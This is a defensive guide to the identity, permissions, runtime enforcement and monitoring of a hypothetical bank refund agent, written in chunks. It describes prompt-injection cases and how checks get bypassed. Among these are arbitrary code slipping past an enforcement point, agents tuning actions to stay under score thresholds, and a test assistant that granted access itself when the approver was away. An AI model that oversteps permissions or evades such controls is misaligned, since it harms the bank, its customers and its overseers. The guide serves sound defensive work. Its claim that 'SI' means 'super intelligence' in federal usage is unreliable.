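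A deployer can use planted test cases to measure how well its reviewers catch mistakes, which it can hardly learn from a record of approvals. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating agents in drug development, treats human review as a control whose timing, effectiveness and failure modes need direct evidence. The bank could add two fake bad refunds a day to the reviewer's queue, with the payment function disconnected for those two. This would take four minutes a day. If the reviewer caught 34 of the 40 fakes planted over 20 working days, the catch rate would be 85%, with a plausible range of roughly 71% to 93%. Reviewers may learn to spot the fakes, so the bank should base them on real past mistakes and change them often. Knowing that fakes are in the queue may also keep reviewers alert.

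The bank should also use these results to decide when an action moves from one tier to another. Having staff approve an action 500 times in a row is not enough reason to make it automatic, because Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue. The approvals are useful evidence about the agent if the same reviewers caught most of the planted cases during that time, but very weak evidence if they caught 13.6%.

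## Giving the agent its own identity and limited permissions

A bank has to turn its tiers into permissions that its account and payment systems enforce. Putting "pay a different account" in the forbidden tier won't prevent the payment if the refund agent's login still allows it. To set these permissions, the bank needs to know which agents it has, and its systems need to be able to distinguish them.

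### Listing the agents

An agent inventory records which agents exist, who owns each one, what each may access and when each will be retired. In the invented example, the refund agent's entry might name the head of complaints as owner, list the account, payment and messaging systems, and set the agent to retire after 12 months unless the owner renews it. Without an end date, an agent left over from a finished project keeps its access while nobody is watching it.

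Six cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom recommend such a registry in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They want systems to refuse any agent or cryptographic key not listed in it, and operators to check it regularly against the agents actually running.

Employees can create agents without telling anyone, so *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) suggests checking for disagreements between program code, deployment records and issued credentials. A running program that holds a credential but appears in no known code is much more worrying than code for an agent that nobody deployed, which is harmless.

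This method can still miss an agent that an employee runs on a laptop under their own login, because the agent has no credential of its own to find. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US standards institute NIST, describes this as a common arrangement that makes it hard to keep a central list of agents.

### Why existing access systems fit agents badly

Companies built their access systems for employees and long-running software services. The access system updates an employee's permissions when they join, change jobs or leave. An engineer registers a service once, it runs for months, and people can read its code to see which other systems it calls.

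Oswal and Cadeddu argue that agents differ in three ways: an agent may exist for a single task, its model chooses actions as it goes, and anyone who can call a model can create one. If the bank starts a new copy of the refund agent for each request, it creates 2,000 agents a day. Registering them by hand at five minutes each would take 167 hours. The bank should instead register the refund agent once and let software issue a credential to each copy.

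The unpredictability matters less here because the refund agent makes the same eight kinds of tool call every time. Oswal and Cadeddu concede that checks inside the agent's own program are enough when its actions are few and fixed, it deals with no outside parties, and nobody else needs to be convinced of what it did. The refund agent meets the first condition, but it deals with outside parties, and others need to be convinced of what it did.

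### Choosing how the agent logs in

The quickest option is to let the agent use a person's login. The agent can then do everything that person can do, and its actions appear in the logs under that person's name. If the refund agent used a complaints clerk's login and the clerk could open any customer's account, so could the agent. If a refund were later disputed, the log would not show whether the clerk or the agent had paid it. NIST warns that this loss of accountability is especially serious for financial transactions.

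A shared service account distinguishes agents' actions from people's, but not one agent's actions from another's. It often relies on a static API key, a secret string that works for whoever holds it. Such keys usually give access to a whole service, and people leave them in configuration files and logs. In an example from SC Media's *Why AI Agents Need an Identity Model, Not Just an API Key*, the log shows that a service account called the expenses system, but not whose expense led to the call.

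A powerful shared account is also risky when an agent oversteps its task while trying to help. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, an opinion piece, describes a test of an assistant built to file access requests. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. The assistant skipped the request and tried to grant the access itself. With an administrator's account, it could have succeeded, and the log would have recorded an ordinary grant by an administrator.

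The third option gives each agent its own identity and short-lived credentials. Before issuing a credential, the computing platform checks facts that the running program cannot set itself, such as what the program is and where it runs. In the system Oswal and Cadeddu describe, credentials last for minutes and nobody registers each copy by hand.

A stolen static key that the bank replaces every 90 days works for another 45 days on average, compared with two and a half minutes for a five-minute credential. Software can do a lot of damage even in those few minutes, and an attacker who controls the agent's machine may be able to keep requesting new credentials. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, a protocol that NIST recommends, helps against simple theft by making the caller prove that it holds a matching private key, so a copied token doesn't work without that key.

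Individual identities take more work to set up. Oswal and Cadeddu's design needs a helper program beside every agent, and they call this requirement the largest obstacle to adoption they have met. They also report that a governed agent needs several times as much code as an ungoverned one, although later agents can reuse most of it. That work is easily worthwhile for an agent that pays out £120,000 a day.

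### Following one refund down the chain

An agent's identity shows the payment system which agent is calling, but not whom the agent is acting for or what it may do. Access tokens, which are signed digital passes, can carry that information.

Suppose a customer, Maya, signs in to the bank's app and reports that a shop charged her £60 twice. The refund agent handles her complaint and delegates the payment to a sub-agent that only makes refunds. The sub-agent then calls the refund tool. The bank's authorisation service issues a new token at each step.

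| Holder (invented example) | Acting for | What the token allows | Accepted by | Lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's app | Maya | File and view Maya's complaints | Complaints system | 30 minutes |
| Refund agent, copy 1204 | Maya | Read Maya's account; request one refund of up to £200 | Account system and authorisation service | 10 minutes |
| Payments sub-agent, called by copy 1204 | Maya | Request a refund of charge 8817, up to £60 | Refund tool | 2 minutes |
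| Refund tool, called by the sub-agent for copy 1204 | Maya | Return £60 for charge 8817 to the account it came from, once | Payment ledger | 1 minute |

From the refund agent downwards, each holder's token can contain only permissions that the previous holder had and that the new holder's role allows. The refund agent cannot pass on access to another customer's account because it has no such access. It does have access to Maya's full account history, but it cannot pass this on to the sub-agent because the sub-agent's role does not allow it.

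The first step works differently because Maya cannot issue herself a refund, so she cannot delegate that power to the agent. The bank gives the agent the power to pay, and Maya's sign-in limits that power to her account. Much advice on delegation assumes that the user is an employee and that the agent should never have more access than the employee does. For instance, Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) reports security guidance that an agent should not retrieve a record its user could not retrieve through the normal app. The refund agent can follow that rule when it reads records, but not when it issues refunds.

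The authorisation service must take the charge number and amount from the bank's records. If it copied them from the model's output, a mistaken or manipulated model could obtain a token for a different charge or amount. The service should also make each payment token single-use. Biometric Update describes a similar design for access requests, in which an identical retry returns the original tracking number without creating a second request. The same approach would stop an agent from paying Maya twice if it resumed after a pause.

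Existing standards cover much of this. OAuth, which is widely used, gives software limited access to a system. Its Token Exchange extension lets an agent act for a person while the token records both identities, and another extension, Rich Authorization Requests, can specify one action on one resource. Transaction Tokens, a specification that NIST describes, are meant to carry this information down a chain of calls and ensure that authority shrinks as agents delegate it. The six agencies add that agents should not start unapproved delegations without an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants.

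### The confused-deputy problem

The refund agent can do something its customers cannot, so it could become a "confused deputy", a trusted component that someone tricks into misusing its authority.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners use a hypothetical procurement agent to illustrate the problem. To save effort, an organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at deployment. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow, gains the agent's excessive privileges, and uses carefully worded requests to change contracts and approve payments. This triggers no alerts, and the logs show a trusted agent doing its usual kind of work, which delays detection.

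This scenario involves a compromised tool, but the confused-deputy problem can occur without any compromised software. In another of the agencies' examples, an agent that installs software updates has permission to write anywhere on the company's devices. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow this, even though the person asking isn't allowed to delete them.

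Suppose a bank customer writes that he is handling his mother's account and asks for a refund of a £180 charge on it. An agent with access to every account might issue the refund in trying to help, and the log would show a routine refund. With the tokens described above, the account system refuses the request because the token covers only the son's account. The refused request lists the son as the customer and his mother's account as the target, so an investigator can see what went wrong.

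The procurement agent's work and the agents around it changed after deployment, so checking permissions only at deployment would not have protected it, even if its original permissions had been sensible. The agencies recommend verifying identity and authorisation at every request. The enforcement software outside the model should do this.

### What NIST has proposed

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example security systems from commercial products, published this draft concept paper for comment in February 2026. The paper sets no requirements.

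The project would cover five areas: identifying agents, authorising them, linking them to the people they act for, logging their actions, and tracking where their prompts and data came from. The main standards it would adapt do different jobs:

- **OAuth 2.0 and the draft 2.1** govern the tokens that let software use a system. The Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools, already relies on OAuth.
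- **OpenID Connect** builds on OAuth to pass on information about who has signed in and what they consented to.
- **SPIFFE** gives running programs cryptographic identities, and a companion program called SPIRE checks the programs and issues those identities.

Booth and colleagues also consider SCIM, a standard for creating and removing accounts across systems, and Next Generation Access Control, which bases decisions on the attributes of users and resources.

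The hardest questions remain open. One is how to establish least privilege, meaning only the access a task needs, when nobody can fully predict what an agent will have to do. Another is who should be allowed to see an answer that an agent has assembled from several sources, since the combination may be more sensitive than any single source.

The project would begin with agents inside organisations and leave out external agents from untrusted sources. A bank controls its own refund agent but not a customer's personal AI agent that files complaints. If the customer has given that agent their password, the bank may be unable to tell the agent from the customer. NIST reports that work on binding consumer agents to their users is still at an early stage.

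The concept paper drew more than 600 responses. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found a consensus among filings to a separate NIST request on agent security that NIST's digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. The NCCoE also outlined a demonstration in software development and deployment that month, according to FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*.

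*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) followed on 27 October with ten design principles. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them as treating each agent as an accountable identity, traceable to whoever launched it, with minimal, temporary and revocable access. Stopping a confused deputy requires several of the principles together: delegation, least privilege, keeping permissions separate from the agent's own choices, and making access decisions by fixed rules.

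NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not yet fully meet every principle. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, announces a summary of the comments and an online resource hub. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies now use for AI.) NCCoE has not yet published the practice guide, which will include example systems that a bank could copy.

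### Do agents need five separate controls?

Oswal and Cadeddu work for Aurite AI, a vendor whose product controls agents, so they have a commercial interest in the answer. They argue that a deployer must answer five questions, each corresponding to what they call a primitive:

1. **Discovery:** does this agent exist, and does the organisation know about it?
2. **Identity:** what is it, provably?
3. **Governance:** may it take this action, decided before it acts?
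4. **Attestation:** what happened, in a form that someone else can check?
5. **Supply chain:** what is the agent made of, and has that changed?

They claim that no primitive can replace another. Their best argument is for discovery, because the systems that identify, authorise and record agents only deal with agents that present themselves, and an unregistered agent is the least likely to do so. Their argument about the supply chain is also good. An agent whose software has been partly replaced can still log in correctly, request only permitted actions and leave an accurate record. Even an edited tool description, the text a model reads when choosing a tool, can change what the agent does.

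But the boundaries are less firm than they claim. In their own system, the governance software blocks any undefined action and records the attempt so that staff can decide whether to define it. They say that half of discovery "falls out of" governance. This reveals new actions by known agents, so it does not undermine their argument about unknown agents. However, the part of their product meant to find unknown agents is a tested library that nothing runs yet. Their abstract describes four primitives as built and running, while their status table lists discovery as partial.

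Identity checks can also catch some supply-chain problems. The six agencies recommend that agents prove they are running the expected, unmodified code. If the bank required this proof before issuing credentials, a refund agent with altered code would not get any. The check would not detect a change that an outside supplier made to a tool description on its own server.

Attestation is harder to replace, because an auditor can put little weight on a system's own account of its decisions. Oswal and Cadeddu address this with a signed record that customers can export and verify without the vendor. They admit that an operator with access to both the database and the signing system could rewrite the record, though anyone holding an earlier export could detect the change. The bank's payment ledger already provides a separate record of completed refunds, but it won't show the agent's refused requests.

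Fully answering one of the five questions does not fully answer another, but they don't necessarily each need a separate product. The list works well as a checklist, but there is no evidence yet that the architecture reduces losses. Oswal and Cadeddu report a small number of private pilots and claim no measured outcomes. They also disclose that one of their verifiers checked nothing for fifty days while its status showed as ready.

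### The refund agent's permission set

The bank can now write down what the refund agent, including its payments sub-agent, may reach.

| System (invented example) | Allowed | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints and refund rules | Read the current complaint and the rules | Open other complaints; edit the rules |
| Accounts | Read this customer's charges and earlier refunds; add a note | Open other customers' accounts; edit or delete notes |
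| Payments | Refund one charge, once, to the account it came from, up to the amount charged; above £200, only with a named person's approval | Make any other payment |
| Messages | Send the standard confirmation to the customer's registered address; send other wording only after approval | Write to anyone else |
| Access and logs | Pass a refund to the payments sub-agent | Change its own permissions; create other agents; alter logs |

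The guidance reported by Help Net Security warns against giving one agent access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally all at once. The refund agent needs some of each, because it sees customers' accounts, reads their messages and replies to them. Its message permissions reduce the risk through fixed wording and a registered address, which leave it little room to leak anything without a person's approval.

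If a customer's complaint contains a hidden instruction to send £5,000 to a stranger, the payment system blocks the transfer regardless of the model's output. Without approval, one manipulated request can cost the bank no more than £200 or the original charge, whichever is smaller. But 2,000 such requests in a day could cost up to £400,000, more than three times the normal daily total. The bank therefore also needs limits that apply across requests.

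The agent's owner should also consider removing permissions the agent doesn't use, such as one it hasn't used in a month while handling 60,000 requests. If the agent is denied access during legitimate work, the owner can add the missing permission after checking why the agent needs it.

Permissions cannot prevent the misuse of access that the bank rightly granted. Suppose the gang with its new accounts submits 300 claims of £90 each. Every member signs in properly, every token names the right customer and a real charge, and every refund goes back to the account it came from. The bank loses £27,000 even though the agent never exceeds its permissions. The same is true if a thief signs in with a customer's stolen password. The permissions determine which account the agent can pay and how much, but they cannot show whether the bank owes the customer the money.

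## Enforcing rules while the agent runs

The refund agent's permissions cap each refund, but they don't check the running total or the agent's earlier actions. For those checks, the bank needs an enforcement point, which is software outside the model that every tool call must pass through. It can allow, change or block each call.

### One refund at the enforcement point

In the invented example, the agent has made its five read-only calls on Maya's complaint about the double £60 charge, and the model outputs a request to refund charge 8817. The harness sends the request to the enforcement point before the refund tool can run. The enforcement point looks up the amount of the charge, any earlier refund and any approval in the bank's own records, not in the model's output.

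The enforcement point then compares the facts with the bank's rules. Maya's refund breaks none of them, so the refund tool runs. If the refund were above £200, the software would save the task and wait for a named person to decide. If the bank had already refunded charge 8817, the software would block the call and tell the model why.

The software can also change a call before letting it through. If a call would refund £600 on a £60 charge, the software could cut the refund to £60, but the wrong figure may mean the model has confused two complaints, so blocking is safer. Changes work best for fields with only one allowed value, such as the account the money goes back to.

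Finally, the enforcement point records the request, the facts it used, its decision and the version of the rules in force. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose keeping all of this so that an auditor can rerun any decision and get the same answer. They warn that the record contains the private data the rules are meant to protect. They suggest storing the decisions, which many people may need to see, separately from the contents of each call.

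Some checks don't need repeating at every call. The bank can confirm once, at the start of a task, that the agent has a registered owner, that nobody has altered its definition since registration, and that it is allowed to run at that hour.

### Why a rule in the prompt enforces nothing

The bank could instead tell the model in the prompt never to refund more than £200 without approval. The model will usually comply, but if it proposes a £300 refund anyway, the prompt can't stop the harness from paying it. According to Kaptein and colleagues, prompting makes bad sequences of steps less likely but doesn't rule any of them out.

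About 100 of the agent's daily refunds are above £200. If the model followed the instruction 99.9% of the time, it would still break it about once every ten days. That rate would hold only for ordinary customers, because an attacker can keep trying different wording until the model fails.

Prompt injection makes this worse. A language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text, so it may treat a sentence in a customer's message as an order from the bank. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a blurred boundary between data and instructions. It cites EchoLeak, a now-patched vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that meant a specially written email could expose private data without the user doing anything.

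Developers can train a model to resist such text, or filter and label the text before the model reads it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) notes that both methods generally rely on what the model has learned and give no hard guarantee.

Only the enforcement point counts as a control, but the bank should still put the rule in the prompt. If the prompt omits the £200 limit, the agent will keep proposing refunds that the enforcement point holds for review, and it may promise customers money that a reviewer later refuses.

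### Rules that depend on history

Kaptein and colleagues define a policy as a function with four inputs:

π(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

A is the agent's identity, including registered details such as its owner and purpose. P is the list of steps the agent has completed on the current task, and s* is the step it proposes to take next. Σ is a record shared by all the organisation's agents. The function returns the probability that s* would break the rule. It must be deterministic, meaning the same inputs always give the same probability, because otherwise nobody could check a past decision.

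An ordinary permission uses only the agent's identity and the type of step, and returns 0 if the agent may use the tool and 1 if it may not. It cannot catch two permitted steps that together leak private data, such as reading an account and then sending a message. A policy that uses P can take the earlier step into account. In one of Kaptein and colleagues' examples, the score for sending anything outside the organisation depends on the most sensitive data the agent has touched. If the sensitivity scale runs to 4 and the agent has read data at level 3, the score is 0.75.

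They treat access control as a special case that ignores history, which slightly oversimplifies it. A single-use payment token records whether the agent has used it, but it can't keep a running total of several refunds.

Suppose a customer complains about a different £150 charge on Monday, Wednesday and Friday. The bank requires approval for any refund above £200, and for any that would take a customer's seven-day total above £400.

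| Refund (invented example) | Amount | £200 limit on each refund | Customer's seven-day total | £400 limit on the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | £150 | Passes | £150 | Passes |
| Wednesday | £150 | Passes | £300 | Passes |
| Friday | £150 | Passes | £450 | Held for approval |

The first limit lets through all £450. Lowering it to £140 would catch these refunds but would also send every honest £150 claim to a reviewer.

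The refund agent treats each complaint as a separate task, so P never contains more than one refund, and the total has to come from the shared record, Σ. If the customer files all three complaints at once, three copies of the agent may each find a total of £0 before any of them has paid. Two of the paper's three authors belong to Kyvvu, a company that sells a policy engine with this weakness. Its shared record updates with a short delay, and Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss violations when many agents run at once. The bank can prevent this by adding each £150 to the total before allowing the payment, and subtracting it if the payment fails.

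A limit per customer doesn't stop a gang that spreads its claims over 300 accounts, so the bank also needs a cap on how fast the agent spends overall.

When several policies apply to one step, Kaptein and colleagues combine their scores:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

Ten policies that each return 0.05 give a combined score of 0.40, so the engine may stop a step that no single policy would have stopped. The combined score is a true probability only if the policies' risks are independent. Two policies that react to large amounts would count the same risk twice. The individual scores aren't reliable probabilities yet either. Calibrating them would take a large set of past tasks with the real violations marked, and Kaptein and colleagues say no such set exists at the scale needed. Kyvvu treats its scores as measures of severity.

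A bank can mostly avoid these difficulties because, according to the paper, most practical policies return only 0 or 1. With such policies, the formula means that a step fails if it breaks any rule.

In this framework, the organisation aims to get as much useful work from its agents as possible while keeping expected violations within a budget, B. The budget alone would be easy to meet, since an engine that blocked everything would have no violations. The budget counts only the score at the last step of each task. The refund agent's last step is a harmless confirmation message, so a doubtful refund two steps earlier would not be counted unless some policy carried its score forward. A bank that adopts this budget should instead count the score at the worst step of each task.

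### What a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a system's steps and halt the system before a forbidden one. The result predates language models but applies to any monitor that works this way.

The monitor observes one run of the system at a time, so it can enforce only rules that it can check from a single run. It can't observe later steps in advance, and the run might end at any moment, so it must halt the system as soon as the steps so far break the rule, even if a later step might have fixed the violation. It must also detect a violation after a finite number of steps, so every violation must happen at a definite point. Rules that meet these conditions are called safety properties. They require that some specified bad thing never happens, but that thing need not be dangerous, so "no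 refunds on Sundays" counts as a safety property.

Schneider's example is a rule that a program may not send messages after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read". It starts in the first, moves to the second when the program reads a file, and then halts the program if it tries to send a message. The refund agent's running total works the same way, with an amount of money in place of the two states. Basin (2012) confirms that access rules based on past actions are enforceable.

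A monitor can never declare the rule "every customer who is owed a refund eventually gets one" broken, because however long a customer has waited, the refund might still come tomorrow. The rule is therefore not a safety property. Adding a deadline of 24 hours makes it one, but a monitor that can only halt the agent still can't enforce it, because the deadline passes whether or not the agent is running. So some safety properties can't be enforced by halting the agent, although every rule that can be enforced this way is a safety property. A monitor that can also act, for example by paying the refund itself before the deadline, can enforce some of the rules that a halting monitor can't.

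Rules about what an agent's replies reveal are even harder to enforce. Suppose the bank doesn't want customers to learn that its fraud team is investigating them. The reply "your refund will take five days" reveals an investigation only if other customers get a different reply, and nobody can tell that from one conversation. The bank can enforce a stricter rule that guarantees replies don't reveal an investigation, such as requiring the same fixed wording for everyone, but this also forbids many harmless replies.

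The result also shows that when several monitors run together, the system obeys all their rules. In a large organisation, the fraud team and the privacy team can therefore each write and maintain their own rules, although the combination may block more honest work than either team expected.

### Every action must pass the check

Schneider's result assumes that the monitor receives a correct and complete account of the system's steps, and that the system can't tamper with the monitor. He points out that a system may have many ways to send a message, some buried deep inside it, and that a rule about sending has to cover them all. At the bank, the payment system might offer a "goodwill credit" function as well as refunds. A limit that covers only refunds would still let the agent pay out the same money as goodwill credits.

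Letting an agent run any code it writes breaks the assumption more thoroughly. Suppose the bank gives the refund agent a tool that runs any program the model writes, on a machine that can reach the payment system and holds a password for it. Only one tool call, "run this program", passes through the enforcement point, but the program could then issue fifty refunds without any of them being checked. Kaptein and colleagues accept that their guarantees hold only if the agent stays inside the environment they control, which they describe as an unproven assumption about the architecture.

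Searching a program's text for dangerous commands is a weak defence. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) suggests detecting file deletion by looking for the relevant command in the code, but a program can delete a file in many other ways.

A better approach is to limit what the program can reach. The bank could run it on a machine with no network connection and no passwords. The payment system could also refuse any request that the enforcement point hasn't signed, so a program that bypassed the check couldn't make a payment. The refund agent doesn't need to run code, so the bank should leave out the code-execution tool.

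The same condition is a useful test of commercial products. Kaptein and colleagues distinguish enforced compliance, where no action can happen without the check, from voluntary compliance, where the agent calls the policy engine itself and might skip it. They write that agents using Kyvvu's engine "call the engine before each step". This is enforcement only if an agent that skips the call can't act. A buyer could check by removing the call in a test system and seeing whether the refund still goes through.

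### Three designs compared

AgentSpec is a small language for writing rules about agents. Each rule has a trigger, a condition to check and a response. The running-total rule might look like this:

```
rule @hold_large_total
trigger IssueRefund
check seven_day_total_over_400
enforce user_inspection
end
```

When a rule's conditions are met, the system can stop the task, ask a person, carry out a preset action or make the model reconsider. A compliance officer can read such a rule, but a programmer still has to write the code behind "seven_day_total_over_400", and a mistake in that code can make the rule fail.

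CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, focuses on defending against prompt injection. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it splits the work between two models. A privileged model reads only the trusted request and writes a plan as a short program. A quarantined model extracts facts from the untrusted material but has no tools. Ordinary software then runs the plan, tracks where each value came from and who may read it, and checks the rules before each tool call. Hostile text can change a value, such as a name or a date, but it can't add a step to the plan. CaMeL also shows that an agent can write code without escaping control if it uses a restricted language and the software running the program checks every call.

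CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, but the refund agent's user is a customer who may be lying. The bank would therefore have to make its own standing task ("handle this complaint under the refund rules") the trusted request and treat the complaint as untrusted data. CaMeL would still not detect a customer who invents a plausible duplicate charge, so the bank would also have to check the claim against its records.

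A policy engine like Kyvvu's is broader than either. It checks each step against the task's history and a record shared by all the organisation's agents. It then lets the step pass, blocks it, or "steers" the agent, which can mean adding a hint to the model's context or asking a person. It works with several common agent frameworks, including Microsoft's Copilot Studio.

| Design | Reported protection | Reported cost to useful work | Added delay |
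|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec (Wang and colleagues) | Caught over 90% of risky programs; prevented every hazardous robot action tested | Success on safe robot tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3% | About 1 to 3 milliseconds per check |
| CaMeL (Peters-Gill and colleagues; Nikolaou and colleagues) | Attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time, against 12.9% without it | At least 17 of 97 tasks blocked with no attack present | Extra model calls |
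| Kyvvu's engine (Kaptein and colleagues) | No experiments | No experiments | Described as modest; not measured |

These figures come from different tests, so they can't rank the designs.

AgentSpec's protection figures are probably too high, because Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks they tested them on. The researchers also judged 58 of the 333 programs the rules flagged to be harmless. At the bank, each false alarm would take up a reviewer's time.

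The evidence on CaMeL's protection is stronger. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) also reports that it stopped nearly all the injection attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of tests, while performing tasks about as well as an unprotected agent. Nikolaou and colleagues' results on useful work are less reassuring. In their run, which used a small model and no attacks, CaMeL completed 49 of the 97 tasks. CaMeL and their extended version of it both blocked 17 tasks, including 6 of the 16 banking tasks. Another 22 tasks failed under both systems because the model's plan was poor, which a stronger model might fix. The blocking results partly from the design. For example, a rule against paying a recipient named in an untrusted document also stops a customer from paying the bill in that document.

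CaMeL's protection also doesn't automatically extend to a group of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and an attack still succeeded. One agent correctly treated some text as untrusted data, but then included it in a request to another agent, which treated the whole request as a trusted instruction. The refund agent could make the same mistake when it hands a payment to its sub-agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues then sent instructions and untrusted data through separate channels, which reduced attack success to 0.0% in their tests, though the system completed fewer tasks. The refund agent could similarly send its sub-agent only a charge number and an amount from the bank's records, with none of the customer's text.

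CaMeL produces its plan before any tool runs, so software can check the plan in advance, which a monitor that only watches the agent can't do. CaMeLoT, the extended version, translates the plan into a model of every path it might take and checks that model against rules about the whole task, such as a requirement that any incident ticket the agent opens must eventually be closed or escalated. In a test with seven deliberately unsafe plans, CaMeLoT caught all seven and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues chose rules beyond what CaMeL can enforce, so the result is weak evidence of how often such plans occur. Checking a plan also can't guarantee that its steps will succeed, since the payment system, for example, may be down when the agent tries to pay the customer.

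### What enforcement costs

Checking is the fastest part of enforcing rules. At 3 milliseconds per check, a refund's eight tool calls would take 24 milliseconds longer, and no customer would notice. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a coding agent took 25 seconds on average to finish a task. Delays become serious when a check requires asking a person.

Blocking legitimate work is a bigger problem. In the robot tests, AgentSpec's rules stopped about 7% of the safe tasks that the robot would otherwise have completed. If the refund agent lost the same share, about 150 customers a day would not get a refund they were owed. Results from household robots are a poor guide for a bank, so the bank should measure its own rate. Kaptein and colleagues recommend running each new rule in a mode that only records what it would have done. If two weeks of records show that the £400 rule would hold 40 refunds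 a day, the bank knows before turning the rule on that it will need another 80 minutes of reviewing a day.

Rules also miss cases that nobody thought of. Wang and colleagues had a language model write rules that caught 87% of the risky programs in the test. Some rules failed because they followed their examples too closely, and others were too broad. People also make both mistakes when they write rules in a hurry. One rule meant to protect important system files covered the files in its examples but not similar ones. Another banned a household robot from pouring any liquid, including water for a plant.

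The bank can reduce the danger by listing what it allows and blocking everything else. This helps with tools and recipients the bank did not foresee, but not with a harmful combination of permitted steps.

Another option is to have a second model judge each action, as Claude Code's auto mode does. A model can recognise a danger that no rule mentions, but it misses some, and its answer may differ from one run to the next. Kaptein and colleagues would allow a model's judgement as one recorded step in the task, to be used as an input to a fixed rule. This division seems sensible, since fixed rules suit amounts and recipients, where the right answer is clear, while a model can judge whether a message to a customer promises too much.

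Kaptein and colleagues also assume that agents don't plan around the rules, but call this assumption fragile. An agent that could see its scores might learn to keep every step just under the threshold.

Facts can change after the check, too. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested an enforcement layer that intercepted 96% of unauthorised actions by simulated robots. When conditions changed during an action, the robots still carried on unsafely in 22% of cases, compared with 100% without the layer. Most refunds take seconds, but if the bank holds each payment for an hour, the fraud team may flag the customer in that time. The payment system should therefore check again before releasing the money.

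The last drawback is that the enforcement point can stop working. The bank can then either let the agent continue unchecked or fail closed, which means blocking its actions until the checks work again. Kaptein and colleagues consider failing closed the only acceptable default where regulation requires guarantees. They add that a check that takes too long should also count as a refusal.

An enforcement point that works 99.9% of the time is down for nearly nine hours a year. Failing closed would delay about 730 refunds in that time, worth about £44,000. If the bank let the agent continue instead, those refunds would go out unchecked, and an attacker who could crash the enforcement point could choose when that happened. Failing closed is therefore the better choice for payments, and the bank can shorten the delays by running a second copy of the enforcement point.

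Failing closed, like a badly timed pause, can cause harm if it interrupts a task halfway. For example, the agent may have paid Maya but not yet added the note to her account, so someone may pay her again. The payment system could avoid this by writing the note itself as part of the refund, so that neither can happen without the other.

### Fixed workflows

Data Protection Report argues that most of these problems come from giving agents too much freedom. The blog recommends giving an agent fixed behaviours and a predefined workflow, and having ordinary code decide when it uses a tool. It warns that a model that chooses its own tools will eventually use one wrongly, and that small errors can build on one another. It considers it a mistake to rely on detecting failures afterwards, and compares this to trying to make aviation safe by investigating crashes.

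The usual objection to a fixed workflow is that it gives up much of what makes an agent useful. Kaptein and colleagues consider the ability to do the same task in different ways part of that usefulness. A fixed workflow can handle only the cases its designers foresaw.

How much the bank would lose depends on how varied its complaints are. The refund agent's calls hardly vary, so code could set their order with almost no loss, leaving the model to interpret the complaint and pick out the charge. But if 3% of complaints didn't fit that order, perhaps because a branch had already refunded half the charge in cash, staff would have to handle 60 cases a day, or ten hours of work at ten minutes each. An agent that investigates company accounts for fraud would lose far more from a fixed order, because each finding determines where it should look next.

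The blog's own comparison, to aircraft control systems that prevent the pilot from climbing too steeply or banking too far, supports something looser than a fixed workflow. Those systems leave the pilot free to choose the route, much as an enforcement point limits refunds but leaves the agent free to choose how it investigates a complaint. CaMeL falls somewhere between the two, because its model writes a new workflow for each request and then can't depart from it.

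The bank should fix the order of the refund agent's steps for moving money, but let the model choose among the read-only tools. The agent could then look up a branch's cash refunds when a complaint requires it, but could never pay a refund before checking for earlier ones.

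## Monitoring agents in service

The enforcement point blocks refunds that break a rule the bank has already written. It can't stop the gang with its new accounts until somebody notices the pattern and writes a rule against it. To notice such patterns, the bank has to record what the agent does and check the records for signs of trouble. In a notice of 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advises organisations to consider live monitoring, alerts for anomalous behaviour, and logs of actions and outcomes.

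### What the log must contain

A log is good enough if someone who has never met the team, such as an auditor, can use it to work out why the agent acted as it did. For Maya's £60 refund, that takes seven kinds of record.

| Record | Entry for Maya's refund (invented example) | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Refund agent, copy 1204, and its payments sub-agent, acting for Maya | Who acted, and for whom? |
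| Instruction | The bank's standing task and Maya's complaint, word for word | What was the task? |
| Context | The charges, earlier refunds and refund rules that the harness gave the model | What information did the model have? |
| Versions | Model, settings, prompt, tool descriptions and enforcement rules in force | Is today's agent the same one? |
| Tool call | Refund charge 8817, £60, with the time | What did the model propose? |
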